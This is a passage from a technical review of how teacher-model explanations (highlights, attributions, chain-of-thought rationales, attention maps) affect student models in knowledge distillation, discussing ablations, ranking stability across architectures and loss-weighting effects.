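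The judge in the table, GPT-5-mini, receives the first question, the teacher's answer and the second question, and predicts the teacher's second answer with and without the explanation. Highlighted sentences, which did not help students, raised the judge's score by 10 to 17 points (14.7 for Qwen).

Much of this contrast probably arises because the judge's prompt, unlike the student's, omits the passage. A quoted sentence is then the only part of the passage in the judge's prompt, and it may contain the answer to the second question. For Llama, even a random sentence from the passage added 4.5 points. The top-scoring sentence added 12.5 points more than that, so the attribution did select something useful. That sentence may not reveal anything about Llama, though, because a sentence that answers one question may simply be more informative than a random one. The size of the gain also depends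 on the judge, since the same Llama sentences added only 3.9 points when DeepSeek-R1 was the judge.

Hong and Roth ran a better test of what the reasoning conveys by giving the judge one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another model's answers. Averaged over the three models, a model's own reasoning added 21.5 points and another model's added 19.6, so about nine tenths of the gain required no information about the particular model. Hong and Roth did not train a student on one teacher's answers and another teacher's reasoning, so nobody knows how much of the student's 15.3-point gain is specific to Llama.

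Written explanations may add less for an observer that already has the full text. In *Would this change your answer?*, simulators received the full transcript of a conversation, and explanations from two Qwen models that had not been trained to explain themselves did not help the simulators. Those explanations were about unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations, so they are only loosely comparable to explanations for reading questions.

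### Training on a language model's reasoning

Hase and Bansal (2021) wrote that earlier studies had used written explanations as training targets without improving accuracy. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) reported that using explanations written by a language model as targets greatly reduced the training data needed. They gave PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples, and it then wrote an explanation and a label for each new input.

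Hsieh and colleagues trained T5 students on the sum of a label loss and $\lambda$ times an explanation loss. A prefix on the input determined whether the student wrote a label or an explanation. At test time every input had the label prefix and the student wrote no explanation, so the gain cannot come from extra computation at test time.

In one of their examples, the problem is to find how much more carpet someone needs to cover a room 11 feet long and 15 feet wide if she already has 16 square feet. A highlight could mark the three numbers, but the written explanation also states that area is length times width, a rule that a small model might otherwise need many examples to learn.

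A student with 220 million parameters, trained on human labels and PaLM's explanations, needed only 12.5% of e-SNLI to beat the same student trained on all the labels without explanations. It needed 25% of the data on ANLI, a harder set of sentence pairs, 75% on a set of commonsense questions, and 80% on arithmetic word problems. When PaLM supplied the labels too, 12.5% of e-SNLI was again enough to beat a student trained on all of PaLM's labels without explanations. The scores measure task performance, so they don't show whether the student became a closer copy of PaLM.

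### Moving, shuffling and cutting the explanation

These savings do not show which part of an explanation the student learns from. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) tested this by breaking up the explanations. Mistral-7B received each question with its gold label and wrote a justification. The students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B. The table gives the students' average accuracy on each of three multiple-choice datasets.

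| Text added to the label | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 58.4 | 69.8 |
| Explanation before the label | 69.5 | 66.4 | 73.7 |
| Explanation before, words shuffled | 26.6 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| Explanation after the label | 72.0 | 70.6 | 76.9 |
| Explanation after, words shuffled | 71.0 | 69.0 | 76.0 |
| 15 key tokens after | 73.3 | 71.5 | 77.7 |
| 15 key tokens after, shuffled | 72.8 | 71.2 | 77.4 |
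| Words chosen by people, after | | | 73.4 |
| 15 words similar to the label, after | 67.0 | 58.4 | 69.2 |

Explanations helped more when they came after the label than before it, for all three students on all three datasets. The average gain was 8.3 points after the label and 5.0 before it. A student that writes the label first answers before it reaches the explanation, so these students did not need to reason at test time. These results come from small models and short questions, and may not hold for long calculations in which the answer depends on intermediate results.

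Wadhwa and colleagues also tested the effect of extra computation directly by training GPT-2 to write filler tokens before the label. Accuracy rose at first, but the improvement levelled off at about 11 tokens, later declined, and never matched the gain from real explanations.

Shuffling the words of an explanation lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average when the explanation came after the label. It did much more harm when the explanation came first. Gemma-2B fell to 20.5% on QuaRel, well below the 50% expected from guessing between its two answers, so it must often have produced no valid answer. Random masking had a similar effect. With 60% of the words masked, students trained on explanations before the label did worse than students trained on labels alone, and they often generated mask tokens until they reached the length limit. Much of the harm may therefore come from students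 failing to finish their output rather than from bad reasoning. When the explanation came after the label, it still helped somewhat until more than 60% of the words were masked, and beyond that students did about as well as with labels alone.

To find the key tokens, Wadhwa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write the explanation before the label, then used integrated gradients to measure how much each token in the explanation contributed to the label. They kept the top 15 tokens out of an average of 36. In seven of nine cases, students trained on only these tokens did slightly better than students trained on the full explanations.

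The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the choice of tokens, because it doesn't include a student trained on 15 random words from each explanation. Random words might also have helped, since keeping 15 of 36 tokens removes 59% of the text, and random masking at almost that rate still left some gain. Adding 15 words with meanings close to the label brought no gain on average, so extra text about the answer is not enough by itself.

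People also chose up to 15 words for each of about 2,000 QuaRel questions. Their selections gained 3.7 points, compared with 7.9 for those made by integrated gradients, but people marked fewer words. Their selections included 59% of the tokens that integrated gradients had chosen, and 73% of the words they marked were among those tokens, which implies that they marked about 12 words per explanation. Wadhwa and colleagues add that a different annotation task might have produced different words.

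The newer ablations described earlier used jumbled explanations (*Regularization Through Reasoning*) and swapped maze traces (Valmeekam and colleagues). Both show that an explanation can still help when it no longer makes sense. The maze students, however, wrote the trace before the path.

### What a bag of key words has in common with a highlight

Fifteen unordered words after a label resemble a highlight, which is also a set of words without grammar or argument. The ablations therefore suggest that highlights do not fail for lack of a coherent argument. Unlike highlighted words, however, the key tokens don't have to come from the input. One QuaRel question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably pitch a baseball faster. Its key tokens include "strength", which connects bodybuilders to fast throws but doesn't occur in the question.

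Students may have gained so much from Mistral's fragments and nothing from Hong and Roth's templates mainly because the fragments add knowledge that a small student may lack, while the templates repeat words from the passage. The experiments can't establish this, because they also differ in their tasks, students and scores, and the word template names one word instead of 15. A direct test would split the 15 key tokens into words that occur in the question and words that don't, then train a student on each group.

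The attributions also mean different things in the two studies. MExGen's scores show what the teacher relied on when it answered. Wadhwa and colleagues' scores show which words a fine-tuned GPT-2 relied on in text that Mistral wrote with the gold label already given. Their students may have learned the task better without learning anything about how Mistral would answer.

### Giving important tokens more weight

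Attributions have been used for longer to distil smaller language models that classify text. Wu and colleagues used an attribution loss, and *Gradient Knowledge Distillation for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) trains the student to match the teacher's gradients as well as its predictions. This improved the student's performance on GLUE and made its behaviour more consistent with the teacher's. The method turns off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because the randomness makes the gradients harder to align.

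Newer methods for training students that generate text more often give greater weight to some words in the teacher's explanation. *Keypoint-based Progressive Chain-of-Thought Distillation for LLMs* (2024) learns these weights by masking. One loss rewards hiding as much of the explanation as possible, and another requires that a model can still derive the answer from the question and the remaining words. Words needed for this receive high weights. This automates the search for key tokens, but it could also favour words that merely state the answer. For example, a model needs only the "B" in "The answer is B because bodybuilders typically have more strength" to derive the answer.

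*Improving Reasoning Capabilities in Small Models through Mixture-of-Layers Distillation with Stepwise Attention* (2026) adds a form of attention regularisation to training on written explanations. Alongside the losses for the answer and the explanation, a third loss trains the student to match the teacher's attention to key information as the reasoning proceeds. Because teacher and student may have different numbers of layers, the method computes a weight for each layer and combines the layers, instead of matching fixed pairs. As with BERT, a student could match this attention without using the highlighted information in the same way, so a higher score would not by itself show that it had copied the teacher's reasons.

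Some schemes weight tokens without using an explanation. *EGAD* (2026) uses the entropy of the teacher's predictions, which is high when the teacher spreads probability over many possible next tokens. Training starts with low-entropy tokens and shifts towards high-entropy ones, for which the student also learns from the teacher's internal features. Entropy measures the teacher's uncertainty, so it doesn't identify the words the teacher relied on. For example, a teacher can be uncertain between two synonyms that don't affect the answer and almost certain about the number that determines it.

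Other researchers select whole explanations or add new inputs. In *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier work focused on the quantity of explanations and so risked passing errors to the student, so they select fewer, better ones. Such errors may matter most when the student writes its explanation before its answer, because Wadhwa and colleagues' students were sensitive to damaged text in that setting.

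Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, add inputs altered to change the teacher's output. If replacing "dull" with "gripping" changes the teacher's label for a review from negative to positive, the pair shows the student which word mattered and in which direction, as the contrast examples of Zaidan and colleagues did in 2007. The teacher's label for the altered review also gives the student an additional training example. To measure what the explanation itself contributes, one would have to compare this student with one given the same number of additional ordinary reviews labelled by the teacher.

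## Whether gains hold across architectures and training methods

A claim that an explanation method works can mean that it beats other methods or that it helps the student at all, and either can be true without the other. Suppose three methods raise one student's simulation accuracy by 3, 2 and 1 points, and lower another student's by 1, 2 and 3 points. The methods rank in the same order for both students, but the second student would do better without explanations.

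### Measuring agreement between rankings

Kendall's τ compares two rankings by checking every pair of items:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Four methods form six pairs. If one student ranks them A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D, the rankings differ only on B and C, so τ is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Two unrelated rankings have a τ of zero on average, and a τ of 0.5 means that two rankings agree on three quarters of the pairs. (A common version of the formula adjusts for ties.)

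Pruthi and colleagues applied this measure to their film-review experiments. They trained three student models with each of the two methods and the plain BiLSTM with multitask learning only, which gives seven rankings and 21 pairs to compare. The middle column of the table shows the average agreement they report.

| Rankings compared | τ as published | τ for the seven attribution methods alone |
|---|---|---|
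| Same student, different training methods | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Different students, attention regularisation | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Different students, multitask learning | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| All 21 combinations | 0.52 | 0.43 |

The published figures are higher partly because the rankings include three controls (no highlights, random highlights and leaking highlights) as well as the seven attribution methods. Leaking highlights came last or joint last in six of the seven rankings. Two students' rankings can therefore both put leaking highlights at the bottom and still differ on which attribution method is best. The last column gives τ recalculated from the published ranks with the controls left out.

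Agreement also varied widely around the averages. The two training methods gave almost the same ranking for the BiLSTM with an attention layer (0.89), but agreed much less for BERT-base (0.35). In multitask learning, agreement between BERT-large and the plain BiLSTM was 0.28 with the controls included and close to zero (0.05) for the seven attribution methods alone. The published ranks give 0.18 for this pair with the controls, so removing the controls explains only part of the drop. With attention regularisation, agreement between BERT-large and the BiLSTM with an attention layer fell from 0.64 to 0.25 when the controls were removed.

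A single τ is a rough measure with so few methods. If two students ranked seven methods at random, τ would have a standard deviation of about 0.32, so a value of 0.3 could easily be chance. All 21 values stay above zero without the controls, which is better evidence of some real agreement, but they all come from one teacher and one dataset.

Small differences in accuracy can also change the methods' ranking. When BERT-base learned from 8,000 reviews by multitask learning, everything except attention highlights scored between 93.8% and 95.2%. Because the two training methods used different numbers of reviews, differences between their results may come partly from dataset size.

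### Which part of the ranking is stable

Attention, integrated gradients and layer conductance did best on average, and they ranked above the other four methods fairly consistently. Comparing each of the three with each of the other four in all seven rankings gives 84 comparisons. The top-three method ranked higher in 76, lower in six and level in two.

The order of the other four methods (LIME, gradient norm, gradient × input and DeepLIFT) is not stable. When any two of these methods are compared across any two rankings, their order is the same 49 times and reversed 54 times, which is what chance would produce.

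DeepLIFT's ranking changed the most between the two students. It ranked second or joint second for BERT-large with both training methods, but tied with leaking highlights for last place for BERT-base in multitask learning. Its highlights raised BERT-large's accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 points, depending on training method and dataset size. In multitask learning, they lowered BERT-base's accuracy by 1.6 points with 4,000 reviews and 0.8 points with 8,000. The teacher and the attribution method were the same for both students, so the difference must come from the students or from chance variation between training runs.

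Only attention and integrated gradients raised accuracy above training without highlights in all 14 combinations of student, training method and dataset size. The gains ranged from 1.3 to 7.0 points for attention and from 0.3 to 7.7 for integrated gradients. Both were largest for the plain BiLSTM with 4,000 reviews, where random highlights also helped. An experimenter could reasonably expect attention highlights to help a new student on film reviews, but could not predict by how much.

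### Other hyperparameters and longer highlights

Pruthi and colleagues also tested whether the ranking depends on the student's hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. They drew four random configurations of the BiLSTM with an attention layer, with different batch sizes, learning rates and vector sizes. They compared the rankings from these four and the original configuration, and report an average τ of 0.95.

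That figure is hard to reconcile with the published ranks, which give an average of about 0.7. For example, layer conductance ranks first and integrated gradients third in one configuration, but integrated gradients ranks first and layer conductance fourth in another. The ranking still seems more stable across these configurations than across architectures, as one would expect.

Seven explanation methods were each tested on four new configurations with two training methods. The student did better with highlights than without them in 55 of the 56 cases, and in the other, gradient × input lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Gains from attention highlights were 1.9 to 3.2 points with attention regularisation and 0.7 to 1.4 with multitask learning. The test didn't include random highlights, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depended on which words were marked.

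The 10% cutoff is also arbitrary, so the next test varied the share of highlighted tokens from 5% to 40%, or from 10 to 80 tokens in a 200-token review. It used BERT-base with 2,000 reviews. Without highlights, the student scored 92.6%. The table shows the change from that score in percentage points.

| Highlights | Attention regularisation, 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | Multitask, 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
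|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.6 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Gradient norm | +0.2 | −0.2 | −2.0 | −2.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Gradient × input | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Layer conductance | +1.0 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Integrated gradients | +1.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
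| Attention | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.7 | +2.0 | +1.4 | +1.8 | +2.1 | +2.3 |

Attention highlights were best at every length. Integrated gradients came second in seven of the eight columns. The exception was multitask learning with 40% of tokens marked, where they fell to fourth and did worse than training without highlights.

Short highlights worked best for most of the other methods, probably because lower-ranked tokens affect the teacher's output less. But with attention highlights in multitask learning, the gain grew from 1.4 to 2.3 points as highlight length increased from 5% to 40%. The best length therefore depends on both the explanation method and the training method, so a comparison at one fixed length can favour some methods.

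### Integrated gradients across three studies

All of these tests use the same dataset and teacher. Two later studies used integrated gradients with other teachers and got quite different results.

| Study and task | Change in score from integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Pruthi and colleagues, film reviews | +0.3 to +7.7 points of agreement |
| *Learning to Scaffold*, film reviews | +1.3, −1.6 and −0.6 points of agreement |
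| *Learning to Scaffold*, photographs | −0.9, −0.6 and −0.2 points of agreement |
| *Learning to Scaffold*, translation quality | −0.08, −0.06 and −0.09 in correlation |
| *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* | +2.7 to +13.4 BLEU |

(The three figures in each row for *Learning to Scaffold* are for increasing amounts of training data. The BLEU figures are for multiplying the maps into the encoder's attention, which was the most successful way to use them.)

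Integrated gradients helped in all 14 settings of the first study but lowered the score in eight of the nine settings of the second. Both studies included a task on film reviews from the same collection, so the type of text can't explain the difference.

Integrated gradients helped in translation, where the student also has the maps at test time, but with Marian-MT as the teacher the gain was only about half that from attention maps. The gain also depended heavily on the teacher. For German, multiplying the student's attention scores by the maps raised BLEU by 9.6 when the maps came from Marian-MT but by 2.7 when they came from mBART. Adding the mBART maps to the scores made no difference, and averaging them with the scores lowered BLEU by 2.6.

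Integrated gradients ranked fourth of the eight methods for German with Marian-MT but seventh for Arabic with mBART, although the translation study describes its rankings as nearly identical across languages. Kendall's τ between the two rankings is still about 0.7 because the other methods mostly kept their order. A high τ therefore doesn't rule out a large change in rank for the one method an experimenter plans to use.

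### Differences in design that could explain the results

*Learning to Scaffold* suggests that fixed explanation methods may have done badly because its students received a score for every token instead of a highlight, but it did not give its students highlights to test this.

The difference might matter for integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the gap between the teacher's output on the text and its output on an empty input. If that gap is 4 for a text of 200 tokens, the average score is only 0.02. The softmax then turns these scores into a target distribution where most tokens get a weight close to 0.5%. A token that scores 0.5 above the average gets about 0.8%, whereas a highlight covering 10% of the tokens gives each of them 5%. If the real scores were this small, the explanation loss would mostly have taught the student to spread its attention evenly.

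Pruthi and colleagues compared the two formats, but only for attention, where the full set of weights did slightly better than the highlight. That result may not apply to integrated gradients, because attention weights already form a distribution and don't need a softmax.

The table lists the main differences and any evidence about their effects.

| Difference between the studies | Evidence about its effect |
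|---|---|
| A highlight or a score for every token | One test, for attention only |
| Weight of the explanation loss | *Learning to Scaffold* found small weights better for gradient methods, but gives no scores for other weights |
| What the student matches to the explanation: last-layer attention, a separate labeller or a learned mix of attention heads | Integrated gradients helped with both of the first two, but no study compared them with the learned mix |
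| Number of steps used to approximate the integral: 50 in the first study and 10 in the second | No direct test |
| Positive and negative scores | In translation, the length of each token's attribution vector, which has no sign, always worked better than the average of its entries |
| Rescaling | In a few translation experiments, rescaling to run from 0 to 1 worked better than softmax |
| Explanations at test time | No direct test |

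The two translation tests suggest that keeping the signs and using softmax could be part of the problem in *Learning to Scaffold*, which did both. But the translation students also had the maps at test time, so these choices may matter less when explanations are available only in training.

The film-review studies also differed in their models and in how much room the students had to improve. A direct test would be to retrain the second study's ELECTRA students with highlights of the top 10% from integrated gradients, changing nothing else. If they then outperformed students trained without explanations, the format would be the likely cause.

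Highlights can also fail when the student is a language model, as Hong and Roth's templates did.

### A controlled comparison of image students

In *A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs*, Balachandran and Prashant (2026) tested more directly whether a gain depends on the student. They used attention transfer, which trains a student to match maps of where the teacher's layers respond strongly.

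The teacher was a ResNet-50 with 23.7 million parameters and 78.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The six students had between 0.3 and 2.4 million parameters. Five were small ResNets of different widths, and the sixth was MobileNetV2, which is built from a different type of block. All six learned from gold labels and the teacher's full probabilities.

Balachandran and Prashant paired each attention-transfer run with a run that used ordinary distillation alone. Both runs had the same teacher, student starting weights, optimiser settings and 200-epoch schedule, so they differed only in the attention-transfer loss. They repeated every comparison with three random seeds.

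| Student | Runs | Average change from attention transfer | Runs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets, five widths | 15 | −0.25 points | At most 4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 | +0.62 points | 3 |

The 95% confidence interval for the ResNets' change runs from −0.43 to −0.07 points. Compared within each seed, MobileNetV2's change was on average 0.87 points higher than the ResNet average. The same teacher and type of map slightly helped MobileNetV2 but slightly harmed the ResNets. In Zagoruyko and Komodakis's original experiments, attention transfer slightly helped distilled students on average.

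Balachandran and Prashant had expected the student's size to matter. In their first runs, which used one seed, attention transfer lowered the smallest ResNet's accuracy by 0.34 points, made no difference to the largest and raised MobileNetV2's by 0.65. This suggested that very small students could not meet the extra requirement. The pattern disappeared when they tested more widths and seeds. Across the 15 ResNet runs, the correlation between size and benefit was weak and not statistically significant (0.31).

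Chance alone can produce an estimated difference of 0.6 to 0.9 points between two single runs. Many of the reported gains over ordinary distillation for image models are no larger than that, so comparisons without repeated runs are weak evidence about which student models benefit.

### The same loss weight can have different effects

The same weight on the explanation loss can affect some students' training more than others'. Balachandran and Prashant used one weight for all students and compared the gradients of the explanation and distillation losses in the first training batch. With that weight applied, the explanation loss's gradient was 11.8 times as large as the distillation loss's for the smallest ResNet, 6.8 times for the largest and 5.2 times for MobileNetV2.

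This could explain part of the difference between designs, but probably not all of it. The largest ResNet and MobileNetV2 had fairly similar ratios, yet attention transfer lowered the ResNet's accuracy by 0.24 points on average and raised MobileNetV2's by 0.62. Reducing the weight a hundredfold for the smallest ResNet removed the harm but brought no clear gain (+0.07 points over three seeds). Increasing it tenfold lowered accuracy by 6.8 points in one run.

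Loss weights are also hard to compare between papers. An early version of Balachandran and Prashant's code summed the map error over a grid of 32 × 32 cells instead of averaging it, which made the loss 1,024 times too large without producing an error message.

The study also tested FitNets, an older method that matches the teacher's full activations at one layer instead of a summary map. FitNets did worse than ordinary distillation in all 15 paired runs, by an average of 1.18 points for the ResNets and 0.39 for MobileNetV2. Among the four ResNets of equal depth, wider students lost more, the opposite of what Balachandran and Prashant expected.

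In one check on 2,025 test images, attention transfer always brought the largest ResNet's deepest attention map closer to the teacher's than ordinary distillation did, but the ResNet was slightly less accurate than with ordinary distillation. A close match between maps therefore does not guarantee a better student. Similarly, attention on the highlighted words did not mean that Ferreira and colleagues' sentiment classifier relied on them.

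These results can't establish that architecture caused the difference. MobileNetV2 was the only non-ResNet student, and its maps came from different points in the network. The experiment used one teacher and one dataset, and Balachandran and Prashant call their significance tests exploratory. They also scored students against gold labels, so attention transfer could have made the ResNets closer copies of the teacher while lowering their accuracy.

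The maps gave a more consistent gain in Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' test on birds with swapped backgrounds, raising agreement for all four student designs. In that test, the maps supplied information that the training labels lacked. On CIFAR-100, they could probably add much less to what the labels and the teacher's probabilities already provided, so whether the extra loss helped could depend on small differences in how each student responded to it.
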